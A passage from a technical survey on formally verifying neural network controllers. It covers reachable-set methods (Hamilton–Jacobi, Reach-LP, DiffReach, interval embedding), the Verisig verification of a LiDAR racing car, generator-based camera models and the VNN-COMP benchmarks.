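over a horizon of T. The solver searches for a point that breaks either bound. If it finds one, training continues with extra samples nearby, and if it proves that none exists, the researchers try a smaller ε.

The example system is an object that moves along a line, with position and velocity as its two states and acceleration as the control input. The network has one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons, about a hundredth as many neurons as DeepReach uses. The time horizon is one second.

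| Error bound ε | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 s | proved |
| 0.27 | 22 s | violation found |
| 0.27, after more training | 2,735 s | proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 s | proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 s | violation found |

Further training could not reach the last bound, so the final result is 0.243. This bound is loose because the function describing the initial set is only −0.5 at its centre. The solver, dReal, ran for 2.7 hours in total. Its formulas contain the network's slopes as well as its output, and Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network.

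Value functions can be verified for systems with more than two states by proving the two properties of the safe set directly, without showing that V is close to its true value. Yujie Yang and co-authors took this approach in 2025 for Cersyve-9, a collection of nine control tasks, and obtained verified neural value functions for all of them. They train in three stages. Pre-training produces a first value function. In adversarial training, the network trains on states that a search has found to violate one of the properties. In verification-guided training, a network verifier replaces that search. It can find violations that the earlier search missed, and it can prove when there are none left.

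Random disturbances require a different equation, for which complete proofs exist only for systems with one state. In *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, Gim, Yang and Kim (2026) study the probability that a plant is in a target set at a given time. Their proof for a one-state game covers the whole region with intervals and rounds every calculation outwards, so that rounding errors cannot invalidate it. Although the result is about a probability, the proof does not rely on samples. They also trained networks for systems with three, four and ten states, but compared those only with reference solutions and simulations. They write that "an empirical loss or sampled maximum alone is insufficient" for a certificate.

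### Controllers that misjudge their own state

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis can also verify a particular neural controller, including one that receives inaccurate measurements. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the measurement error e as a second disturbance. The controller π is fixed, so there is no best command to look for, and the term H becomes

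H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d).

For a neural controller, this minimum is difficult to compute exactly. Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands that the network could give for any measurement within the allowed error, and then assume the worst command in that range. This makes the safe set smaller but keeps the argument sound. They store V on an ordinary grid, so the method has the grid's dimension limit and numerical error.

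They applied it to a rover with three states (two position coordinates and a heading) that steers around obstacles in the dark. The allowed error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis, and the horizon is five seconds. Bounding the network took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving for V took about 20 seconds. For a conventional controller on the same rover, 10,000 simulations from each grid point, with random errors, missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found.

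In a simpler test with one obstacle and a neural controller of 256 hidden neurons, NNV produced unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. It took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took under 30 seconds on a graphics processor.

The result is a finite-horizon guarantee for a nonlinear plant with three states and depends on the assumed error bound. In another example, an aircraft follows a runway using a network that estimates its position from camera images. Lin and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors remain within limits that cover 99.68 per cent of the errors seen in test images. They did not verify the vision network, so the proof does not cover a larger error on a new image.

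### Dimensions computed and dimensions proved

| Work | States | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 80 | comparison with a known solution |
| Feng and colleagues | 13 | statistical guarantee |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | proof that runs stay in the set |
| Lin and colleagues | 3 | finite-horizon guarantee, apart from grid error |
| Solanki and colleagues | 2 | proved bound on the error of V |
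| Gim and colleagues | 1 | proved bounds on a probability |

The six-state entry is the planar quadrotor from the previous section. Its network is a Lyapunov function, but the proof also shows that the plant stays in the set. Counting such proofs, the largest computed dimension is about 13 times the largest proved one. The ratio is closer to two if the computed system must be a robot whose equations do not split into independent parts.

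## Reachable sets for systems with dozens of states since 2020

Researchers have computed reachable sets for systems much larger than the competition's 12-state plants, either by choosing linear plants or by enclosing the states in simpler shapes. One system with a neural controller has 270 states. At this size, though, researchers have mostly bounded where a system can go without proving that it meets a safety requirement.

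### Linear plants

In a linear plant, the next state is

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + c,

where A, B and c are fixed. Only the command u, which comes from the network, is nonlinear. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, use this in a method called Reach-LP. CROWN first encloses the network between two linear functions of the state. Substituting these into the plant's equation gives an expression that is linear in the state, and a linear program can find its largest value over the current set.

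Their smallest test plant is an object on a line, with position p, speed s and one-second steps:

next p = p + s + 0.5u, next s = s + u.

Suppose that p and s both lie between −1 and 1, and that CROWN has shown

−0.5p − s − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5p − s + 0.1.

Substituting the upper bound gives

next p ≤ 0.75p + 0.5s + 0.05 ≤ 1.3,
next s ≤ −0.5p + 0.1 ≤ 0.6,

and the lower limits are −1.3 and −0.6. A tool that keeps only the range of u, from −1.6 to 1.6, gets limits of ±2.8 and ±2.6 instead. Its box has more than nine times the area after a single step.

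When the current set is a box, the linear program has an explicit solution. The largest value of m·x + k is

m·x_c + |m₁|ε₁ + … + |m_n|ε_n + k,

where x_c is the centre of the box and the ε's are half its widths. For a six-state quadrotor, this formula cut the run time from 2.4 to 0.11 seconds without changing the result.

Hu, Fazlyab and co-authors had published a tighter but slower method, Reach-SDP, in 2020. It uses semidefinite programming, which can exploit quadratic relations such as w(w − v) = 0, which always holds for the input v and output w of a ReLU. A linear program cannot use this equation because it contains products of unknowns, but a semidefinite program can treat each product as a new unknown in a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. The number of products grows with the square of the number of neurons, so larger networks quickly require much more computation.

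Everett and colleagues compared the methods using the object on a line and a controller with ten hidden neurons. The excess in the table is the area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box containing simulated runs, minus 1.

| Method | Initial set | Time | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, keeping only the range of u | whole | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | whole | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
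| Reach-SDP | whole | 43 s | 207 |
| Reach-LP | 16 pieces | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 pieces | 670 s | 12 |

Splitting the initial set let Reach-LP compute tighter bounds than Reach-SDP did without splitting, in less than a hundredth of the run time. The gap in speed widens with depth. For a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds.

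The six-state quadrotor has a controller with 64 hidden neurons. Its plant is linear because the commands are the thrust and the tangents of the two tilt angles. Reach-LP bounded the reachable states over 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, allowing for bounded noise in both the motion and the measurements.

The 270-state example models a component of the International Space Station and has three control inputs. Reach-LP took about 25 seconds on a desktop computer. Everett and colleagues don't state the network's size or the horizon for this example, and they don't check a safety requirement.

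High dimension adds little computation when the plant is linear. A box in 270 dimensions has 540 bounds, and the formula above needs 540 multiplications for each, or about 292,000 per step. But splitting, which helped greatly with the two-state plant, becomes impractical if many states vary, because halving all 270 ranges would give about 2 × 10⁸¹ pieces.

A nonlinear term can make reachable sets harder to bound than hundreds of extra states do. Everett and colleagues also tried a two-state oscillator whose spring force includes the cube of the position. They needed semidefinite programming for the plant itself, and the bounds over six steps were relatively loose.

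### How boxes gain volume

Boxes take the least memory to store, but they can grow even when the true set does not. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates every point about the origin by 45 degrees at each step. An upright square of starting states keeps its size and shape, but after one step it stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide, with twice the area. The next step of the calculation rotates this larger box, including its empty corners, and encloses it in a still larger one.

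If the set turns by θ degrees per step, with θ up to 90, the width of the box grows by a factor of cos θ + sin θ each step. The table gives the size of the box after one full turn, when the true set is back where it started.

| Turn per step | Steps | Width, relative to the start | Area, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 16 | 256 |
| 30° | 12 | 42 | 1,800 |
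| 10° | 36 | 199 | 40,000 |
| 1° | 360 | 480 | 231,000 |

Smaller steps make the box wider, because each step adds new empty corners. As the steps shrink, the width after a full turn approaches e^(2π) times the original, or about 535 times.

Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect. Any set that can tilt with the motion avoids it in this example. A zonotope can be rotated exactly. A polytope with more faces fits the rotated square more closely, but Everett and colleagues found that run time rises in proportion to the number of faces. Taylor models also reduce the effect, as Iraky and Sogokon point out in *TERA* (2026).

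### Interval embedding and a platoon of 50 vehicles

Interval embedding, the method behind immrax, has this growth but is fast, since one simulation of a box's 2n bounds covers every run of an n-state plant. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) adapts the method to neural controllers by using CROWN-style linear bounds on the network in the equations for the box.

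One algorithm in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) divides the current box of possible states into pieces at every control step and runs CROWN on each piece. The example in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) is a nonlinear four-state vehicle whose controller has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The vehicle starts in a square 0.1 units wide, with its heading and speed each known to within 0.005. The controller updates its command every 0.25 seconds and the bounds extend for 1.25 seconds, so they cover only five commands.

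In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) scaled the method up to platoons of 1, 4, 9, 20 and 50 vehicles. Each vehicle moves in a plane and has two position and two velocity states, so the longest platoon has 200 states and its box has 400 bounds. Only the leader has a neural network controller, which again has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, giving it 10,802 parameters. The other vehicles, 49 in the longest platoon, follow with a conventional tracking rule. Each position coordinate starts within a range 0.05 units wide, the initial velocities are known exactly, and the horizon is 1.5 seconds.

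The short horizon matters. Consider a follower whose position error p and speed error s obey

p′ = s, s′ = −p − 2s.

The gains are illustrative and do not come from the platoon. The true errors die out quickly. But a box does not record that a positive p goes with a pull in the negative direction, so the widths of the two ranges follow

w_p′ = w_s, w_s′ = w_p − 2w_s.

The term −p has become +w_p, while the damping term keeps its sign. If the speed error is zero at the start, the true range of p shrinks to 56 per cent of its initial width in 1.5 seconds, while the computed range grows to 1.6 times that width. The computed range may still be useful at that point, but after 15 seconds it is about 430 times its initial width, while the true range has practically vanished.

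The same weakness appears on a single quadrotor. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) ran immrax and their own tool, DiffReach, from 128 random initial sets. immrax was slightly faster, but in up to 95 per cent of cases its numbers overflowed and the box became infinite. Its finite boxes were much looser than DiffReach's, even after they split each initial set into 64 pieces.

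### Six quadrotors with 72 states

DiffReach, which Shen and Chou published in July 2026, keeps more information than a box but less than a full Taylor model. It stores the states as

c + Az + I,

where z contains the initial state, rescaled, and time. The matrix A records how each state depends on each component of z, and I is an interval for the remaining error. An optional extra term captures some curvature. The next table counts the numbers needed to store one set.

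| Representation | 12 states | 72 states |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 24 | 144 |
| Linear Taylor model | 192 | 5,472 |
| Taylor model of degree 2 | 1,284 | 200,000 |
| Taylor model of degree 4 | 28,584 | 97 million |

The linear form is also convenient for a graphics processor, since most of the work is multiplying matrices of fixed size.

With a neural controller, DiffReach computes each control step in two stages. First, CROWN bounds the command above and below by linear functions of z with the same slope. DiffReach then follows the plant's equations with the command held constant. Both stages use the same variables, which preserves the relationship between state and command. According to Shen and Chou, earlier combinations of Taylor models and CROWN typically lost this relationship by reducing the state to a box before applying CROWN.

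The largest DiffReach example is a swarm of six quadrotors, each with 12 states and three commands. They fly in six directions while spring-like forces pull them towards the swarm's centre. The initial positions and velocities are uncertain by 0.05, so 36 of the 72 states vary at the start. DiffReach bounded 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, or two seconds of flight, in 0.20 seconds. That is only 0.06 seconds longer than it took for a single quadrotor, although the swarm's matrix A has 34 times as many entries.

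The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulation can miss extreme cases but cannot exceed the true range, so the computed ranges are probably somewhat closer to the true ones than this ratio suggests. The excess is much larger when measured by volume in many dimensions. If all 18 position ranges were 1.37 times as wide as the true ones, the box around the positions would have about 290 times the true box's volume.

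The other large example is a ten-joint arm that moves in a plane and is controlled by setting its joint accelerations. The joint speeds are uncertain by 0.1 radians per second, and the horizon is 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. The table gives the range of positions the arm's tip can reach.

| Method | Horizontal width | Vertical width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
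| DiffReach, whole initial set | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

Without splitting, the computed widths are 1.8 and 2.0 times the simulated ones. Splitting into 512 pieces lowers the ratios to 1.5 and 1.4. The looseness probably comes from the arm's geometry. An error of 0.1 radians per second in a joint's velocity can put its angle off by 0.1 radians after one second. The last link's direction depends on all ten joints, so it can be off by a full radian, and a straight line approximates a sine poorly over that range.

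Shen and Chou count 40 states for the arm. Ten angles and ten speeds would be enough to describe an arm whose commands are accelerations, so about half of the 40 are probably redundant. The arm would then have 20 states by the definition used for the other plants.

Neither example appears to have a neural controller in the loop. The paper describes none for the swarm or the arm, and Shen and Chou's appendix specifies networks only for the single quadrotor and for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object. The 72-state and 40-state results therefore show how far the set computation scales but do not count as records for learned controllers.

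### Longer flights of a single quadrotor

The single quadrotor has 12 states and a neural controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on it over horizons up to five times as long as those in their main experiments. Each entry in the table is the median volume of the computed set divided by the volume found by simulation.

| Initial set | 1× horizon | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
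|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| Eight pieces | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

These medians exclude cases in which the computed set became infinite. That happened in 42 per cent of cases with the whole initial set, and in 24 per cent after Shen and Chou split the ranges of the three angles into eight pieces in total. Splitting keeps the set finite in some difficult cases, which then count towards the median, so the second row is not always lower than the first.

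The failures are a bigger problem than the medians. If the volume covers all 12 states, a ratio of 18.6 is an excess of only 28 per cent in each direction, whereas an infinite set gives no information. The failures may occur because at each step a Taylor-model tool has to find an error interval that the plant's equations map into itself, and there may be none if the set is too large. The quadrotor's equations also contain the tangent of the pitch angle, which has no finite bound once the computed range of pitch includes 90 degrees.

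Shen and Chou report much steadier ratios, from 1.3 to 1.9, for a discrete-time model of the quadrotor. The model is a neural network that predicts motion under planned commands. It has only three states, the position coordinates, which makes the problem far easier than the 12-state closed loop.

The controller's training can also make the sets smaller. Shen and Chou add a penalty to the usual training loss,

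log(1 + total width of the computed ranges over all steps),

and adjust the network to reduce it. Training starts with one-step predictions and large initial sets, then moves to longer horizons and smaller sets, because the computed ranges would otherwise be too large for stable learning. The resulting networks performed slightly worse at their tasks but had substantially tighter reachable sets.

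### From a reachable set to a certified controller

An over-approximation of the reachable set certifies a controller only if it is small enough to prove a stated requirement. Soundness and speed are not enough, because the whole state space is a sound over-approximation for any controller and takes no time to compute.

If a quadrotor's position and velocity are each uncertain by 0.05 and nothing corrects the error, it could be off by up to 0.15 to either side after two seconds, a range 0.30 wide. Bounds with an excess factor of 1.37 would overestimate the width as 0.41. They could prove that the quadrotor stays within a corridor 0.50 wide around its planned path, but not within one 0.35 wide, even though it would be safe there too.

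| Plant | States | Hidden neurons | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on a line | 2 | 10 | 5 steps | requirement proved |
| Simplified quadrotor | 6 | 64 | 1.2 s | bounds |
| Arm | 40 | no network described | 1 s | bounds |
| Swarm | 72 | no network described | 2 s | bounds |
| Platoon | 200 | 200, in the leader only | 1.5 s | bounds |
| Space station component | 270 | not stated | not stated | bounds |

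Everett and colleagues proved that the object on a line ends in a goal region after five steps and avoids a forbidden region on the way. Reach-SDP could prove this with the initial set split into 16 pieces.

Bounds on reachable sets can be useful even without a requirement to check them against. Shen and Chou's planner compares candidate plans by the size of their reachable sets and penalises plans that might enter a forbidden region. It ran about ten times a second on a real robot arm pushing the T-shaped object. The guarantee covers the learned model of the object's motion, so it applies to the real object only if engineers also bound the model's error.

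### Weak coupling and repeated parts

Shen and Chou's 72-state swarm consists of six identical 12-state quadrotors coupled by springs. Without the springs, a 12-state analysis would be enough for any number of quadrotors. With them, the problem is still easier than a general 72-state one, because the other five quadrotors affect each one only through the position of the swarm's centre, which is three numbers. If one quadrotor is 0.06 out of place, the centre moves by 0.01. An engineer could bound the centre's motion first and then treat it as a disturbance to a 12-state plant. DiffReach computes all 72 states together, but the same structure makes its task easier, because an error in one quadrotor has a smaller effect on the others.

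In the platoon, the network takes the leader's four states as input and controls only the leader. The network's part of the analysis therefore involves four states, however many vehicles follow. The other 196 states belong to the 49 followers, which all have a conventional controller and the same equations.

The arm has fewer states than the swarm but much stronger coupling, since every joint moves all the links beyond it. The arm's bounds were looser even though its horizon was half as long. A swarm controlled by one network that reads all 72 states would also be strongly coupled, because each of the 18 commands would depend on all six quadrotors. Uncertainty about one quadrotor could then affect the other five at the next control step.

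## Controllers with large networks, range sensors and cameras since 2020

A plant with few states can still need a large network, particularly if the controller uses a laser scanner or a camera instead of reading the states directly. So far, closed-loop proofs have covered only fairly small networks. The annual competition's unicycle controller, with 500 hidden neurons, appears to be the largest network verified over dozens of control steps and a full initial set. The table compares it with other large controllers.

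| Plant | Hidden neurons | Horizon | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking spacecraft | 512 | 40 steps | stays below a speed limit, for half the range of starting velocities |
| Unicycle | 500 | 50 steps | reaches a goal region |
| Aircraft advised by VerticalCAS | 270 | unlimited | no near-collision, for two of the eight advisories tested |
| Racing car with a laser scanner | 256 | 70 steps | stays 0.3 metres from the walls |
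| Quadrotor | 192 | 50 steps | reaches and holds an altitude |

Network sizes in the thousands of neurons come from different ways of counting. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have 13,500 neurons between them, but only one network runs at a time, and Bak and Tran ran them on rounded states instead of bounding their neurons. The Decima scheduler uses thousands of neurons for one decision, but these are copies of the same 48. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) write in *Case Study* that the Verisig tool had earlier scaled to a dozen layers of about 100 neurons, or roughly 1,200 in total, but they do not say whether that test included a plant. None of these is a single controller with thousands of separately trained neurons and a proof that bounds all of them over a long run.

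### A racing car that steers by laser

Ivanov and colleagues used the racing car in the table to find the limits of Verisig. The plant's four states are two position coordinates, speed and heading. The throttle is fixed at a setting that gives a top speed of 2.4 metres per second, so the network only steers, by up to 15 degrees to either side. Ten times a second, the network receives the distances that a laser scanner (LiDAR) measures along rays in different directions. A full scan has 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees.

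To close the loop, a tool needs a formula for what the scanner would measure in each state. The car drives through straight hallways joined by right-angle turns, so every ray within range ends at a flat wall. If the wall is at a perpendicular distance d and the ray meets it at an angle φ, the ray's length is

d / sin φ.

The car's position determines d, and its heading determines φ. Speed has no effect. The network's inputs are all functions of three plant states, however many inputs there are.

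Some rays are much harder to bound than others. If a wall is 0.75 metres away and the heading is uncertain by one degree in either direction, the length of a ray at right angles to the wall varies by about a tenth of a millimetre, while a ray at 10 degrees to the wall can be anything from 3.93 to 4.79 metres long. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow each possibility as a separate path. Ivanov and colleagues therefore expect the work to grow exponentially with the number of rays. In their tests the average number of paths stayed between 1.3 and 3.0, but they had cut the initial set into very small pieces.

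The car starts within a range 20 centimetres wide, drives for seven seconds and takes one turn. The researchers first split the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and used narrower pieces if the proof failed. They trained the controllers with the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3.

| Training | Hidden neurons | Rays | Controllers verified | Average hours per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
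| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.1 and 1.6 |
| DDPG | 256 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 4.5 and 4.7 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| TD3 | 256 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 1 of 1, except for two pieces | 3.3 |
| TD3 | 256 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – |
| TD3 | 128 | 61 | 0 of 1 | – |
| TD3 | 256 | 61 | 0 of 1 | – |

Ivanov and colleagues put the limit at two layers of 128 neurons and about 40 rays, but no controller had both. The 41-ray proof is slightly incomplete because two of its 100 pieces had not finished after 24 hours. The slowest successful proof, for a 256-neuron DDPG controller with 21 rays, took about 465 hours of processor time across its 100 pieces.

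For the TD3 controllers with 21 rays, doubling the width of both layers made the network's part of the analysis about five times as long. Increasing the number of rays from 21 to 41 left that part at 11 or 12 minutes per piece but raised the total from 2.0 to 3.3 hours, even though the pieces were narrower. In all the successful proofs, the network accounted for only 5 to 20 per cent of the time, and the car and scanner models took up the rest.

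The training algorithm also affected whether verification succeeded. Verisig failed on one of the smaller DDPG controllers but verified all three of the larger TD3 controllers. In simulation, the controllers that were hard to verify reacted sharply to small differences in the starting position.

The researchers then drove a real car with each of the twelve 21-ray controllers, ten times in each of two hallways. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with most reflective surfaces covered, and in 72 of 120 with them uncovered. One verified controller crashed in all ten of its uncovered runs. Of the two controllers that Verisig could not verify, one avoided the walls in eight of these runs and the other in none. When a surface reflects a laser ray away, the scanner reports open space where there is a wall. The scanner model did not include such faults, so the proofs did not cover them.

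### Why inputs cost more than neurons

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can avoid most combinations of active and inactive neurons. In a network with a single hidden layer, each ReLU neuron switches along a flat boundary in the input space. With two inputs the boundaries are lines, and N lines divide the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. With n inputs, the limit is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

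where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of N. The network is linear within each region, so a linear program can check a requirement there.

Ferlez and Shoukry prove in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that an algorithm can find and check all the regions in time polynomial in the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed. The time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The table gives the largest possible number of regions.

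| Inputs | 500 neurons | 1,000 neurons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125,251 | 500,501 | 4 times |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 16 times |
| 12 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 4,300 times |

Without this geometric argument, 500 neurons would have 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, combinations.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum within each of several groups of linear functions, then the maximum of those minima. It does not extend to deep networks in general. The number of regions in a deep network can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* showed that even one input is enough for NP-completeness if there are many layers. A lattice network can represent the same functions as a deep ReLU network but may need exponentially more neurons.

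The same method can check one step of a closed loop with a linear plant. In each region the next state is a linear function of the current one, so a linear program can test whether the next state stays inside a chosen set with flat faces. If it does for every region of the set, a plant whose state starts in the set never leaves it.

In practice, the difficulty of analyzing a network depends mostly on its unstable neurons, whose input can be positive or negative within the set under analysis. The other neurons are linear within that set. Suppose that 500 neurons with a single input switch at evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. An input range 0.01 wide contains only two or three of those points, so nearly all the neurons are stable, whereas all 500 are unstable over the whole range. A wider initial set therefore makes the same network harder to analyze.

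Two networks that compute exactly the same function can also differ in difficulty. Take a neuron whose input v always lies between 1 and 3. It is stable, and its output is v. The expression

2 + ReLU(v − 2) − ReLU(2 − v)

has the same value but contains two unstable neurons. Relusplitter, a program that generates test problems for verifiers, makes networks harder in this general way, by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function.

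### Replacing the camera with a generator

The length of a range sensor's ray follows from geometry, but no comparable formula gives the image that a camera records from a given position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, a 2021 paper on aircraft taxiing, therefore replaced the camera with a second neural network, called a generator. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a version of this system.

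The generator has four inputs. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, which are plant states. The other two are latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8, which represent changes in the surroundings. The generator turns these four numbers into an image, and the controller turns the image into a command. Together they form one network with about 203,000 parameters, and a verifier can split its four-dimensional input box instead of a space with one dimension per pixel.

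The competition's 60 checks on this system ask whether a simpler controller can stand in for the combined network. For each region of states x, the verifier has to show that

Ax + b + e₁ ≤ network output ≤ Ax + b + e₂,

where A and b define a linear controller and e₁ and e₂ are fixed error limits. A reachability tool can then analyze the loop with a linear controller and bounded noise. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60 checks, of which 59 hold and one fails. The failure means only that the linear approximation needs wider error limits in that region, and not that the aircraft is unsafe.

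A closed-loop proof built this way covers every image that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, but not real photographs that the generator cannot reproduce. The proof does not show that two latent variables can account for all the variation in light, weather and ground markings. Engineers can compare generated images with real ones, but only for a finite sample. The runway proof by Lin and colleagues had a similar gap because it assumed limits on the vision network's error.

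Another set of checks in the same competition tests a generator more directly. The generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four latent variables, and produces an image of the vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the estimate must be close to the original distance. The combined networks have five inputs and between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Of the 21 checks, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved eight, refuted twelve and left one undecided. A refutation may mean that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place or that the second network misjudged the distance in a correct image, and the check does not distinguish between the two.

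If a tool bounds the command first and the plant's motion afterwards, errors accumulate over several control steps. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) address this by joining the generator, the controller and the plant's equations into one network that maps the current state to the next (composition), which preserves the link between state and command. They then chain several copies of that network (unrolling), much as whiRL does with policies for computer systems.

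The chained network is deeper and may also have more inputs. If the surroundings can change from one image to the next, each step needs its own latent variables. For the taxiing aircraft, a network chained over k steps would then have 2 + 2k inputs, or 22 for ten steps.

### Millions of neurons in one pass

The largest network in VNN-COMP is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and, based on its standard design, about 13.6 million hidden neurons. Each of the 18 properties to be verified states that the label stays the same under slight changes to parts of the image, ranging from one pixel to the whole image of 150,528 numbers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18. The maximum size has not increased recently. VGG-16 entered the competition in 2022 and was also the largest network listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen,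 Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

Some networks in the competition are far smaller than VGG-16 but harder to verify. One, with 275 parameters and six inputs, combines a controller for a planar quadrotor with a Lyapunov function, and a small ReLU network stands in for the plant. The tool PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 requirements for VGG-16 but none of the 68 that α,β-CROWN proved for the quadrotor network. A likely reason is that the quadrotor network's input set is wider. Each check on VGG-16 covers slight changes to one photograph, so most neurons probably stay either active or inactive. The quadrotor's stability condition has to hold throughout a ring of states around the target.

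More hardware helps mainly with memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided networks between two graphics processors. Their largest test network had 4,096 inputs, a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and more than a billion weights. Dividing both the weights and the intermediate results halved the peak memory on each processor, from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. The test measured memory use, and they did not use the resulting bounds to prove a requirement.

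That method loosened the bounds on deeper networks. For one with six layers of 256 neurons, they were off by more than 700. A second method divided only the stored weights. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and used 34 to 39 per cent less peak memory on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used this method to prove a property of an image classifier.

Neither method removes the main memory limit in branch-and-bound, which comes from the slopes of the lower lines. The verifier adjusts these slopes separately for each neuron in every case it examines. For the six-layer network, the slopes take up about 1.5 GB and the weights take up 1.5 MB, so dividing the weights saves almost nothing.

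A controller in a loop is small by comparison, even if every control step counts as a new copy of the network.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Passes | Neurons in all passes | Hidden layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 50 |
| Quadrotor | 192 | 50 | 9,600 | 150 |
| Racing car | 256 | 70 | 17,920 | 140 |
| VGG-16 | 13.6 million | 1 | 13.6 million | 15 |

VGG-16 has about 540 times as many neurons as the unrolled unicycle controller. Verification is difficult because the sequence of layers is long and the plant's equations come between one pass through the network and the next. For the car, the scanner's equations come between passes too. Any excess in the bounds carries into the next pass, where it can make more neurons unstable.

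Sosnin and Tsay (2024) measured the effect of depth with the number of neurons held constant in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*. For a linear plant with four states, they trained 100 controllers with six layers of ten neurons and 100 with one layer of 60. They gave a mixed-integer solver one hour per controller to find how far the plant could move in a given direction over four steps. Unrolled over those steps, both types have 240 neurons, arranged in 24 layers for the first type and four for the second.

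The solver needs a range for every neuron before it starts, and Sosnin and Tsay computed these ranges in several ways. The gap in the table is the average percentage difference between the solver's initial estimate and the true answer.

| Method for the ranges | Gap, six layers | Solved | Gap, one layer | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron separately | 2,217,424 | 76 | 15,089 | 100 |
| CROWN | 463,992 | 73 | 850 | 100 |
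| CROWN with optimised slopes | 8,302 | 82 | 338 | 100 |
| Linear programs, tightest version | 3,134 | 96 | 195 | 100 |
| Exact ranges | 40 | 100 | 25 | 100 |

A good controller brings the plant closer to its target at every step, so the true ranges should shrink. In one example that Sosnin and Tsay plot, for a four-layer controller, only the exact ranges shrank, while the ranges from every other method grew exponentially with depth. Computing exact ranges requires solving two mixed-integer problems for each neuron. For the six-layer controllers, computing them took 19 minutes on average, for 60 neurons and four steps.
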